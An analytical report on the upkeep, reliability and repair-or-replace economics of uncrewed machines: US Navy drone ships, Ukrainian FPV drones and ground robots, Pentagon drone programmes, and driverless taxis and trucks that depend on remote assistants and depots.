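Software may complicate Orca's upkeep. To save time, the programme used software that Boeing had written for an earlier vehicle. The Navy told GAO that it had no licence to the data and could not see the code, so it had to rely on Boeing for any change. If a software fault kept the submarines in port, naval engineers could not fix it themselves. The Navy plans to buy more of the rights.

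### Delays and new orders

Reliability is only one reason the Navy has so few uncrewed ships, and possibly not the main one. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (June 2026) attributes much of the slow progress to turnover among senior leaders and to separate offices for ships, submarines and aircraft. Uncrewed vessels competed for money with traditional ships in the same offices and usually got little. The Navy also fixed the requirements for Orca and its large uncrewed ship early, which made it hard to change the designs as engineers learned more.

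GAO interviewed more than 200 officials for this work, but its public report does not discuss breakdowns. This is weak evidence that they were rare, because the audit ended in March 2025 and the public version leaves out classified details. How a programme is organised also affects reliability, since an engineer who finds a weak pump during a trial can replace it with a better one only if the programme has the money and freedom to change its design.

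The Navy accepted the recommendations and put its robotic programmes under one acquisition executive in 2025, though GAO still lists all the recommendations as open. The Navy also abandoned the separate large ship because its experimental medium vessels had proved capable of more missions than expected. It combined the requirements for large and medium ships in one medium programme, for which Congress provided $2.1 billion in July 2025. Builders can use commercial shipbuilding standards where possible, which lets more yards compete.

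On 2 June, Barrett (2026) reported in *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* that the Navy had chosen seven companies for sea trials. By 29 September it had ordered 30 ships, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*. The three builders, Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies, had all completed successful tests at sea, according to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026). In the roughly four months between selection and order, each ship could have made at most a few 30-day voyages. By late October one of the Navy's drone boats was on its first deployment, according to Seck (2026) in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*.

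The Navy may lease some of its future uncrewed ships instead of owning them. Programme officials told GAO about a $4.3 billion plan for companies to have up to 65 vessels available for lease by the 2031 fiscal year. If the Navy paid only for days when a ship could sail, the owner would lose money on every breakdown and would have good reason to invest in better pumps and spare parts. The owner would have much less reason to do so if the Navy paid a flat rate and covered the repairs itself.

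## Replacing machines instead of repairing them

An *expendable machine* is one so cheap that its owner plans for its loss and can choose whether to repair it. The small attack drones that Ukraine flies by the million are an example. They cost a few hundred dollars each, and most fly only once. The usual type is the first-person view (FPV) drone, a four-propeller aircraft that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a target, where it explodes. By contrast, the owner of an uncrewed ship that breaks down in mid-ocean will pay for a tug.

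FPV drones are the best example of armies fielding unreliable machines. During Jajcay's six months as a volunteer in a Ukrainian drone team, about a quarter of the drones had a technical fault that kept them on the ground (*I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, 2025). Yet Ukraine built 3 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine*, and was on course for 8 to 9 million in 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) attributes 60% of the Russian army's losses to them. People steer these drones, so the example concerns unreliable hardware and offers little evidence about autonomy.

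### When repair pays

Suppose a new machine costs P and lasts L hours, so that each hour of service costs P/L. A repair that gives an old machine R more hours saves its owner from buying those hours in the form of a new machine, at a cost of P × R/L. Repair therefore pays only if:

Cost of repair, including transport and waiting < price of a new unit × share of life restored

If a machine costs $1,000 new and a repair would restore half its life, the repair is worth at most $500. Suppose the part costs $150, the technician's time and travel cost $200, and hiring a substitute machine costs $20 a day. If the part takes ten days to arrive, the repair costs $550 and the owner should buy a new machine, assuming one is available at once. If the part takes two days, the repair costs $390 and is worth doing.

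In war, a repaired drone may last as long as a new one. If the enemy shoots down a reusable drone on one sortie in ten, either will fly about ten more sorties on average, provided that nothing wears out first. Almost any repair that costs less than a new drone is then worthwhile. But if the drone has come down near enemy positions, a soldier could be killed retrieving it.

Even a single-use drone can be worth repairing before it flies. A Ukrainian battalion commander quoted in LB.ua's *We have to invest our own funds* (2025) prefers spending 4,000 hryvnias on a replacement part to writing off a drone that cost 20,000 to 25,000. The repaired drone can still make its one flight, and the part costs no more than a fifth of the drone's price.

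### Cost per completed mission

Repair-or-replace compares two ways of keeping the same design in service. To choose between designs, an owner can compare what each spends to get a job done:

Cost per completed mission = (unit price × chance of loss per sortie + running cost per sortie) / chance of success per sortie

Jajcay estimates that the materiel for an FPV sortie costs about $500, and 43% of his team's sorties succeeded. The drone never comes back, so each success cost about $1,160 in materiel. If the team could salvage nothing from the quarter of drones that would not take off, the cost per success rises to $1,550.

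The table compares his drone with an imaginary reusable one that drops a munition and flies home. Both leave out the crew's pay.

| Drone | Unit price | Chance of loss | Running cost | Chance of success | Cost per completed mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use | $500 | 100% | none | 43% | $1,160 |
| Reusable, light losses | $15,000 | 2% | $150 | 70% | $640 |
| Reusable, heavy losses | $15,000 | 10% | $150 | 70% | $2,360 |

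The costly drone is the better buy if it survives more than about 23 sorties on average. Better parts help it reach that number only if faults, rather than enemy fire or jamming, cause most of the losses.

A price change can reverse which drone is cheaper per hit. Some FPV drones trail an optical fibre, which makes their control link immune to jamming. A 50 km spool of fibre used to cost around $300 and now costs about $2,500, while an ordinary radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350, according to the Kyiv Independent. Suppose that a fibre drone costs the same as a radio drone plus the spool, leaving out the warhead, and that radio drones hit 30% of the time, at $1,170 per hit. At the old fibre price, a fibre drone had to hit 56% of the time to match that. At the new price, it would cost more per hit even if it never missed. Fibre still makes sense where jamming is heavy. If fibre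 drones hit 60% of the time, they are cheaper per hit once radio drones hit less than about 7% of the time.

The cost of a successful strike depends as much on what counts as success as on the drone's price. Another weapon had already hit most of the targets Jajcay's team attacked, and a mortar shell costs less than $100. The team did something only an FPV drone could do in less than 10% of its missions. If the share were 5%, each such strike would cost $10,000. Jajcay concluded that NATO armies should buy mortars and a smaller number of better drones.

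The case for replacement is stronger for interceptor drones, which Ukraine uses against incoming attack drones. They cost $3,000 to $5,000 and succeed 68% of the time on average, according to UNITED24 Media, so an interception costs at most about $7,400 in drones. The Russian Shahed, a long-range attack drone, can cost more than $100,000.

### Faults, jamming and enemy fire

Few sources separate malfunctions from enemy action. In Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*, Robert Brovdi, who commanded a Ukrainian drone regiment, put the effectiveness of both armies' FPV drones at 20% to 40%. He blamed failed electronics, early detonation, jamming and small-arms fire, but did not say how much each contributed. Jajcay's records are more detailed, but they cover a single team in one of the hardest sectors of the front.

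| Outcome of a sortie | Share |
|---|---|
| Hit the target and exploded | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target but did not explode | about 10% |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming | about 3% |
| Lost to interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Everything else | about 10% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the causes he measured. It presumably includes missed targets, dead batteries and collisions with trees and power lines.

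Defects in the drone or its warhead stopped up to a third of all the drones the team unpacked, more than enemy jamming did. The table makes jamming look like a much bigger problem than faults because it leaves out drones that never took off. Of every 100 drones unpacked, about 25 could not fly. The other 75 would produce 32 successful strikes, 23 losses to enemy jamming and seven or eight unexploded warheads. The true share lost to defects is somewhat lower than a third, because a software update in the field fixed some of the grounded drones.

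Jajcay's team also turned down requests because of weather, interference or technical trouble. Counting those requests, it completed only 20% to 30% of the missions commanders asked for.

Some later designs have done better. Helsing's HF-1, a costlier strike drone, did poorly at first, but a soldier told DW that it has hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk since the manufacturer acted on feedback. Only about 10% of Ukraine's long-range drones reach well-defended targets, according to a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

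Russia loses drones on a similar scale. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) reports 408,000 hit between January and late October, or nearly 1,400 a day. Of these, 248,000 were fixed-wing aircraft, 125,000 were multirotor drones and 35,000 were Shahed types. Ukraine checks the hits on video. The count excludes drones that crashed on their own, so it doesn't measure how many Russia lost to faults.

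### Unfit on arrival

Serhii Sternenko, who heads a large drone charity and is a critic of state procurement, estimates that up to 60% of the FPV drones the Ukrainian state buys are unusable or need major rework (Haladei, 2025, *Up to 60% of state-ordered FPV drones unusable or require reworking*). His estimate gets some support from the Third Separate Assault Brigade, which told LB.ua that it checks every drone it receives and modifies half of them. Neither figure contradicts Jajcay's 25%, which covers only faults that prevent take-off, because many of these drones would fly well somewhere else.

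Much of the trouble is that drones become obsolete. Once the enemy learns which radio frequency a drone uses and jams it, the pilot loses the video feed. TechRadar's *"The second life of drones"* reports that a frequency stayed usable for about six months in 2023 but now lasts three months or less. The state orders 10,000 to 20,000 drones at a time, and Sternenko reports delivery delays of one to six months, so a drone can become obsolete in a warehouse before it ever flies.

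Other defects arise when buyers choose suppliers on price. A manufacturer may fit a poorer camera to win a contract, or supply one battery where strong winds require two. *NAUDI has highlighted critical risks associated with procurement of fibre-optic FPV drones* reports that in 2026 Ukraine's defence industry association asked for mandatory quality control on a purchase of hundreds of thousands of fibre-optic drones, warning that the army might otherwise receive the cheapest and least usable models.

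Ukraine has tried to shorten the wait for new equipment by letting units choose their own from an online marketplace. In its first two months in 2025, the marketplace delivered 38,683 drones to 12 brigades, with delivery taking ten days on average. *What do front-line units pick most* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that by November 2026 units had ordered more than $2 billion of equipment, and that items in stock took about eight days to arrive. Fast delivery makes replacing a drone more attractive relative to repairing it.

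### Workshops behind the front

Brigades run workshops that adapt new drones to their part of the front. Technicians swap video transmitters, change control frequencies and solder extra batteries together. One drone usually takes 30 minutes to an hour, including setup, according to Zaichyky's *About the drone workshop that helps to destroy the russians*. If half of 8 million drones a year needed this work, it would occupy 1,000 to 2,000 full-time technicians.

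Some units lack the time or parts to refit their drones, so they send them elsewhere. Crews began by using military chat groups to offer drones whose frequencies were jammed in their area to units in places where those frequencies still worked. The trade grew into ReDrone, a workshop run by Sternenko's foundation that refits up to 2,000 drones a month. It strips drones with bad frames or faulty fibre coils and uses their motors and controllers to repair others. Its output is about 0.3% of Ukraine's FPV production, so units must either do most refitting themselves or fly drones without it.

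A lack of common parts slows both repair and replacement. TechRadar recommends shared standards for connectors and frequencies, so that a pilot could move a transmitter from one drone to another without taking both apart. Small Wars Journal (2026) also blames the "zoo" of different systems for poor reliability and difficult sustainment. But if many drones used the same radio, an enemy that learned to jam it could ground them all at once.

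### Ground robots

Ukraine's ground robots carry ammunition, food and water to the front and bring back wounded soldiers. They completed 203,019 of these missions between January and November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November, or more than 1,000 a day. The rescue and army robots of the early 2000s ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures, but a robot that failed that often could still finish many short supply runs.

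The totals exclude robots that set off but did not arrive, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate or a cost per completed mission. But the benefit of a completed mission is unusually large, since soldiers would otherwise have to cross ground that Russian drones watch constantly, so an army can accept many wrecked robots.

Ukrainian drone units struck more than 3,000 Russian ground robots by mid-September 2026 and destroyed or disabled over 500 in August alone, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026). The number struck had passed 4,000 by late November, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026). The Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally stood at only 3,213 for the whole war. The larger number may include robots that survived a hit or were hit more than once. Ukraine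 says the losses have forced Russia to put soldiers and armoured vehicles back on supply runs, which would mean Russia cannot replace robots as fast as it loses them.

A stuck robot is a special case of the choice between repair and replacement. Nothing has broken, so once freed it can serve out the rest of its life, and the only difficulty is reaching it. In November 2026 a robot drove onto sand beside the road between Kramatorsk and Druzhkivka, and members of a mobile fire group, whose usual job is shooting down drones, helped get it out. Closer to the enemy, rescuers would face the danger that the robot was meant to keep people away from. A robot with a broken motor or gearbox also needs a mechanic, and if it is too heavy to carry, it needs a vehicle to take it to one.

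### Replicator and its successors

In August 2023, citing Ukraine's experience, the US Defense Department announced the Replicator initiative, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems in the air, on land and at sea within two years. The department called them "attritable", which the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) defines as comparatively cheap systems that the department is more willing to risk losing. Officials intended to replace each design much sooner than usual. The department would avoid sustaining each one for decades but would have to train people on new models more often. The research service also raised the question of how many people would be needed to operate thousands of machines.

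A former defence official said the department had fielded only hundreds by the summer of 2025. Others close to the programme told MeriTalk that this was major progress and that thousands more were on contract.

Responsible Statecraft, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that some Replicator systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to build in quantity. Some existed only as a concept when the Pentagon chose them, and it struggled to find software that could command many different drones together. One uncrewed boat drifted away after its steering failed (DroneXL, 2025). These reports don't include a failure rate. The Pentagon's inspector general examined whether the first systems could meet commanders' needs in the Pacific, but its report, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025), is classified.

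In late 2025, Replicator was absorbed by a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Planned spending has since grown to $54 billion, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026).

A separate effort, the Drone Dominance Program, is buying single-use attack drones. Its manager told senators that it had committed $1.1 billion over 18 months and would base its purchases on how drones performed in trials with military operators (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). In the first trial, early in 2026, only 24% of drones reached 10 km. In the second, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 km (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). Range clearly improved, but the first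 result is a share of individual drones, while the second counts models, which could pass even if some of their drones fell short.

Production has been harder to fix. Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that after more than five months, firms had delivered 13,440 of the first round's 22,320 drones, all of which were due within four and a half months. Three of the 11 firms had finished. All the drones delivered by three of the firms were still awaiting inspection, which could be because of faulty parts or just paperwork. Roblin thinks the delays were most likely caused by a shortage of motors, batteries, sensors and chips from outside China, since US law bars the military from using Chinese ones.

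### What an owner needs before giving up on repair

Replacing machines requires factories that can keep up with losses at a low price. Ukraine and Russia manage this with mass-produced Chinese components. Senator Roger Wicker told the same hearing that American drones cost five to 25 times as much as Chinese ones. At ten times the price, Jajcay's $500 sortie would cost $5,000, and each success would cost about $11,600.

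The owner also has to put up with failed missions. At a 43% success rate, it takes five drones to have at least a 90% chance of at least one success, if they fail independently. Drones facing the same jammer do not fail independently, because a jammer that stops the first will probably stop the other four. Jajcay's sorties lasted about 15 minutes each in ideal conditions, so sending five drones one after another would take over an hour.

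Replacing machines instead of repairing them also requires that their failures not hurt anyone nearby. One in ten of his team's sorties left an unexploded warhead at the target, and drones that lost their signal fell to the ground. Cities would not accept these dangers, which armies tolerate on the battlefield.

Replacing machines moves much of the labour of keeping them at work into factories, supply depots and workshops rather than removing it. Suppose a single-use drone takes five hours of work to build, ship, check and prepare. At a 43% success rate, that is nearly 12 hours of labour per completed mission, not counting the pilot or the navigator who helps find the target.

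Some civilian work could meet these conditions. Weather services already release balloons carrying cheap instruments and recover few of them. Small drones could map the edge of a wildfire in an evacuated area, and floating sensors could take measurements in the open ocean, where losing a few would leave only small gaps in the data. A machine can even work around people if it is too light and slow to injure them. A robot vacuum cleaner that stops while cleaning does no harm, and a technician's visit may cost more than the machine is worth.

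Replacing machines instead of repairing them is a poor fit for delivery drones over a city, however cheap the drones become, because a falling one could hit somebody. Even in empty country, a landowner or regulator may insist that the operator collect lost machines and their batteries. The operator would then have to pay to find and reach them, whether or not it repaired them.

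## Driverless vehicles: remote help, depots and breakdowns

A driverless taxi that stops in a traffic lane holds up everyone behind it and, unlike a cheap drone, costs too much to abandon. Its owner has to get it moving again, preferably within minutes. Much of the public evidence on how companies do this comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026).

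### From stoppage to return to service

A taxi driver does many small jobs besides driving, such as noticing a soft tyre, shutting a door a passenger left open and mopping up a spilt drink. In a driverless service, other people have to do these jobs.

Some stoppages begin with a hardware fault. For example, a stone may crack the cover of a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The car's self-checks detect the bad data, and the software determines whether the remaining sensors are good enough to reach the depot. If they are not, the car pulls over. One support agent talks to the passenger while another arranges a tow. At the workshop, a mechanic fits a new lidar and calibrates it, which means measuring where it points so that its readings line up with those of the cameras. The work may take an hour or two, but the car also has to wait for the tow truck, the part and a free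 bay.

Sometimes a driverless car's software cannot work out how to proceed, even though nothing has broken. For example, a removal van may block the only lane while its driver waves cars past on the wrong side. The car stops and sends a request, with camera images, to a remote assistant, who answers a question or proposes a path. The software checks that the path is safe before following it.

Most companies do not let remote staff steer. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, limits its remote assistants to giving information and advice, much as a dispatcher would help a human driver, Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. He was replying to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. Tesla replied that, as a last resort, its staff can drive a stranded car remotely at up to 10 mph, which can save waiting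 for someone to reach it. If remote help fails, a roadside worker has to drive the car away or call a tow truck.

Charging, cleaning and scheduled calibration are more predictable. A car low on charge drives itself to a depot, where attendants plug it in, clean the cabin and wipe the sensors. This takes time and labour, though it doesn't count as a failure. A car that spends two hours a day at the depot is available for at most 92% of the day, but this matters little if those hours fall in the middle of the night.

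| Event | How the operator finds out | Who restores the car | What causes delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | Self-checks or a passenger's report | Tow crew, then a mechanic | Travel, parts, workshop space |
| Situation the software cannot resolve | Request from the car | Remote assistant, or a roadside crew if that fails | Queue for an assistant |
| Routine need | Battery level, mileage, cabin check | Depot staff | Shortage of chargers or attendants |

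Heavily used cars need routine maintenance often. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company's 3,000 cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides each week. That is about 190 miles and 19 rides per car per day, or nearly 70,000 miles a year. If a set of tyres lasts 40,000 miles, each car needs a new set every seven months, and mechanics have to fit about 100 sets a week across the fleet.

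### Disengagements and other counts of human help

California's disengagement reports were the first widely used measure of how often people had to help self-driving cars. Companies testing these cars in the state had to report each time the technology failed or the test driver took over for safety. In early 2025, section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations required them to give the type of road, who had ended the self-driving, and the cause in plain language.

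Campaigners and journalists divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and ranked the companies. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives 2025 figures of under 700 miles per disengagement for Nuro, nearly 20,000 for Waymo and 60,000 for Amazon's Zoox. By this measure Zoox did about three times as well as Waymo, although Waymo ran a far larger driverless service. The group also claimed that Nuro's cars were "unable to go 700 miles" without human intervention, which misreads an average. If disengagements occurred at a constant rate, more than a third of the intervals between them would be longer than the mean.

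The rankings mislead for other reasons too. The reports covered only test vehicles, so they left out the miles Waymo's cars drove in commercial service. A company trying new software on crowded streets will have more disengagements than one that repeats a familiar route. Test drivers had to judge what was dangerous, so a company that told them to take over early looked worse than a less careful one. And if a car stops, receives advice from a remote assistant and drives on, that does not count as a disengagement.

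Amnon Shashua, chief executive of the Israeli driver-assistance company Mobileye, applied a measure from reliability engineering, mean time between failures (MTBF), to driving errors that lead to a crash. He estimated that human drivers make one such error roughly every 50,000 hours of driving. If 50,000 driverless cars were on the road at once and drove only as well as people, about one would crash every hour, and he doubted that society would accept that.

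Mobileye built two separate sensing systems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. If each makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 10,000, and the errors are independent, both will err in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Heavy rain can impair both systems at once, so the real interval would be shorter. A mean time between failures (MTBF) that counts only dangerous errors is useful for judging safety but not upkeep, because a car that stopped whenever its software was unsure might hardly ever cause a crash but would constantly need rescuing.

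In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by GM, had 1.5 operations workers per car, and that they intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars were in remote assistance only 2% to 4% of the time, and that the software resolved many requests before a person acted. Cruise told CNBC that a car requested help every four to five miles and that the company had about one remote assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 cars.

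The newspaper's figures and the company's are compatible. At 10 mph, a car takes 24 to 30 minutes to cover four or five miles, so receiving help 2% to 4% of the time means between half a minute and just over a minute of help per request. An assistant covering 15 to 20 cars would be busy about half the time. Staffing a post around the clock takes 5.25 employees, on the same assumptions as for drone patrols, so Cruise would have needed about 0.3 remote assistants per car. The other 1.2 workers per car were presumably cleaners, mechanics, roadside crews and other support staff. If so, better driving software could have eliminated only a minority of the jobs.

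### How many cars one remote assistant can support

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff intervened. Waymo disclosed that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo has 3,000 cars, so each assistant on duty covers about 43. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo employs 70 remote operators, but 70 is the number on duty at once. Keeping that many on duty day and night takes about 370 employees, or one for every eight cars.

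Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, though they have since relaxed the rule. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty. The rule reflected worries about safety and taxi drivers' jobs, so it does not show how much help cars from Baidu and its rivals needed.

California now collects better data on cars that get stuck. In 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's driverless taxi services, began requiring companies to report "stoppage events" (CPUC, 2024). A stoppage event is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that it is not always possible to tell afterwards whether the car needed the help.

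*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops involving remote assistance from July to September 2026. That is one every 204 miles, or about a day's driving for one car. If Hubbard's figure follows the California Public Utilities Commission's definition, it excludes requests that assistants answer in seconds. Nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger, but Waymo has to support those too.

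The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Waymo claims in its letter to Markey that better software has materially reduced requests per mile and will continue to do so. Two quarters are too short a period to test that claim. It is also possible that short requests became rarer while long stops did not.

At California's rate, four million miles a week would produce about 20,000 stops. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or 36 minutes per stop, so long stops probably take up only part of their time. They also answer short requests and check whether cabins are empty and clean, and some must be free for busy periods. Even if each car made a request every five miles, as Cruise's did, 70 assistants would have 53 seconds for each one. A company can therefore handle frequent requests with few assistants if each request takes only seconds and they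 do not all arrive together.

Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. With one assistant on duty for every 43 cars, it would need about 470 assistants on duty and 2,450 on the payroll. The same fleet would need more than 50,000 human drivers if each car worked 12 hours a day. Remote assistance therefore costs little compared with the labour it replaces, even if requests per mile stop falling.

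Engineers can also remove some causes of requests. In 2022 about 90% of remote interactions at Motional, another developer of driverless cars, involved unusual stationary obstacles. After improvements to lane changing and avoidance, the share fell to about 6%, according to Motional's reply. Both figures are shares of all interactions, so they do not measure how far the total fell.

Remote assistants can cause errors as well as fix them. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. A company that rushes its assistants so that it can employ fewer of them may get more such mistakes.

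Zoox wrote in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are. If they are overstretched, it can call in more people, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of taxis available. A shortage of assistants can therefore take working taxis off the road.

### Depots and small fleets

Waymo described its remote assistants as a relatively small part of the staff supporting its cars. Many of the others work in depots, often for partner companies. Moove has managed the fleet in Phoenix, Uber arranges cleaning and repairs in Austin and Atlanta, and Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive does similar work in Nashville. If each of 3,000 cars needs 45 minutes of cleaning, charging and inspection a day, an average of 94 people must be working at any moment. That is more than the 70 remote assistants, even without counting staff for repairs, towing and security.

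New cities are expensive to support because each needs some local staff, however few cars it has. Keeping a two-person roadside crew on call day and night takes 10 to 11 employees. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg estimates that Waymo had just over 50 cars in Houston and more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area in September 2026. With one such crew, Houston would have one roadside employee for every five cars, while San Francisco, even with four crews, would have one for every 29.

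The cost of an idle car depends on its price. Baidu says its RT6, a taxi built for driverless service, costs under $30,000, while Waymo has not announced a price for its cars. Assuming a price of $100,000 per car, each percentage point of availability lost in a fleet of 20,000 idles 200 cars, worth $20 million. Keeping spare sensors at the depot may therefore cost less than buying more cars.

### The San Francisco power cut

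On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that the car can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and had no notable trouble for the first few hours.

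At about 5 pm the requests began to far exceed normal levels. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. It had begun recalling cars at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power.

Waymo (2026) reported in a CPUC filing that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Not all of the 1,593 stops happened at dark traffic signals, since ordinary congestion can also hold a car for two minutes. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, a company spokesman told KQED, and emergency workers moved cars in two instances.

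Some accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. The city's transport agency, SFCTA (2026), wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area. Even so, SFCTA reports serious disruption. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires operators to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

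Suppose a company has 20 assistants handling signal checks, and each check takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. They can keep up with 30 requests a minute, but if a power cut doubles that to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. To prevent this, the company would need at least 30 assistants, ten more than on an ordinary day.

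The waiting cars then worsen the problem by blocking traffic. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Remote assistants might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if each request goes separately to whoever is available.

An evening like this would barely change a quarterly average, because the 1,593 stops equal only about 1% of the stops Waymo's cars made in California in the third quarter of 2026. A company that set its staffing by that average would have enough people on nearly every day of the year but far too few during a power cut, an earthquake or a mobile network failure.

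Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). Even so, Waymo has relied partly on software to prevent a repeat. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals surge. According to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), a Waymo lawyer told a safety forum that a car should sometimes proceed without waiting for a reply. This removes a safety check to keep traffic moving, so it is worthwhile only if the software handles dark junctions well without help.

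### Faults in shared software

A fleet whose cars all run the same software can also stop all at once, even when nothing is wrong with the roads. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company halted its driverless service nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. Spare cars would not have helped, because they ran the same software and needed the same permits.

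Most software recalls are less disruptive. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars to correct how they behaved around stopped school buses. A company can usually send such a correction to its cars over the air, without a mechanic. Engineers do most of the work, which is finding the fault, then writing and testing the correction.

A company may also restrict where its cars drive until it has fixed a problem. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Hubbard estimates that Waymo's California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose to about 357,000 in September as access to freeways returned. The timing suggests that the pause reduced demand, although seasonal changes may also have contributed. Counting working cars would not have revealed this loss, because the cars could still run on other streets.

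### Trucks on highways and in mines

A driverless truck on a highway is harder to rescue than a taxi because help may be hours away. Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston, about 240 miles apart, in 2025. If repair crews are stationed only at the two ends, a truck that breaks down halfway is two hours from help. US rules also require the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning devices within ten minutes. A truck with nobody aboard cannot do that, so Aurora and Waymo asked regulators to let them use flashing beacons on the cab instead.

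The number of roadside crews on such a route depends more on its length than on how many trucks use it. Ten trucks need almost as many crews as 100 if the owner promises to reach any breakdown within an hour. But if trucks travel between fixed terminals, technicians can inspect them at each end, clean their sensors and replace worn tyres before they fail. Aurora has helped set up a programme in Dallas that trains technicians in diagnostics, sensor calibration and vehicle repair.

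Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, day and night, from Texas and Pennsylvania. If none of them answers a request, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora did not tell Markey how often its trucks need help, so they cannot be compared with Waymo's cars on this measure.

Mines have used driverless haul trucks since 2008, in much easier conditions. The mine owns the roads, keeps them smooth and controls who drives on them. It can fit a positioning device to every other vehicle so that the trucks can locate them. A workshop and fuel bay are usually on site, and a mechanic can reach a stopped truck without crossing public traffic.

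Rio Tinto, which mines iron ore in Western Australia, estimated that each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a truck with a driver. Loading and hauling costs were about 15% lower. The extra hours amount to 8% of a year, and many of them probably came from eliminating meal breaks and shift changes. They are not evidence that driverless trucks break down less often. If a truck broke down once every 100 working hours on average, working 700 more hours a year would mean seven more repairs.

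Even at a mine, one failure can stop all the driverless trucks at once. They rely on a wireless network, and if it goes down they have to stop until it returns. But a stopped truck on a private road does not delay an ambulance, and the mine's own staff can clear it.

### How much upkeep has slowed expansion

Waymo has grown quickly despite its need for maintenance and remote help. Its monthly rides in California rose from 72,595 in December 2023, according to Platform Aeronaut, to 1,528,823 in September 2026, a 21-fold increase. Upkeep may have made those rides more expensive, but Waymo does not publish its cost per mile.

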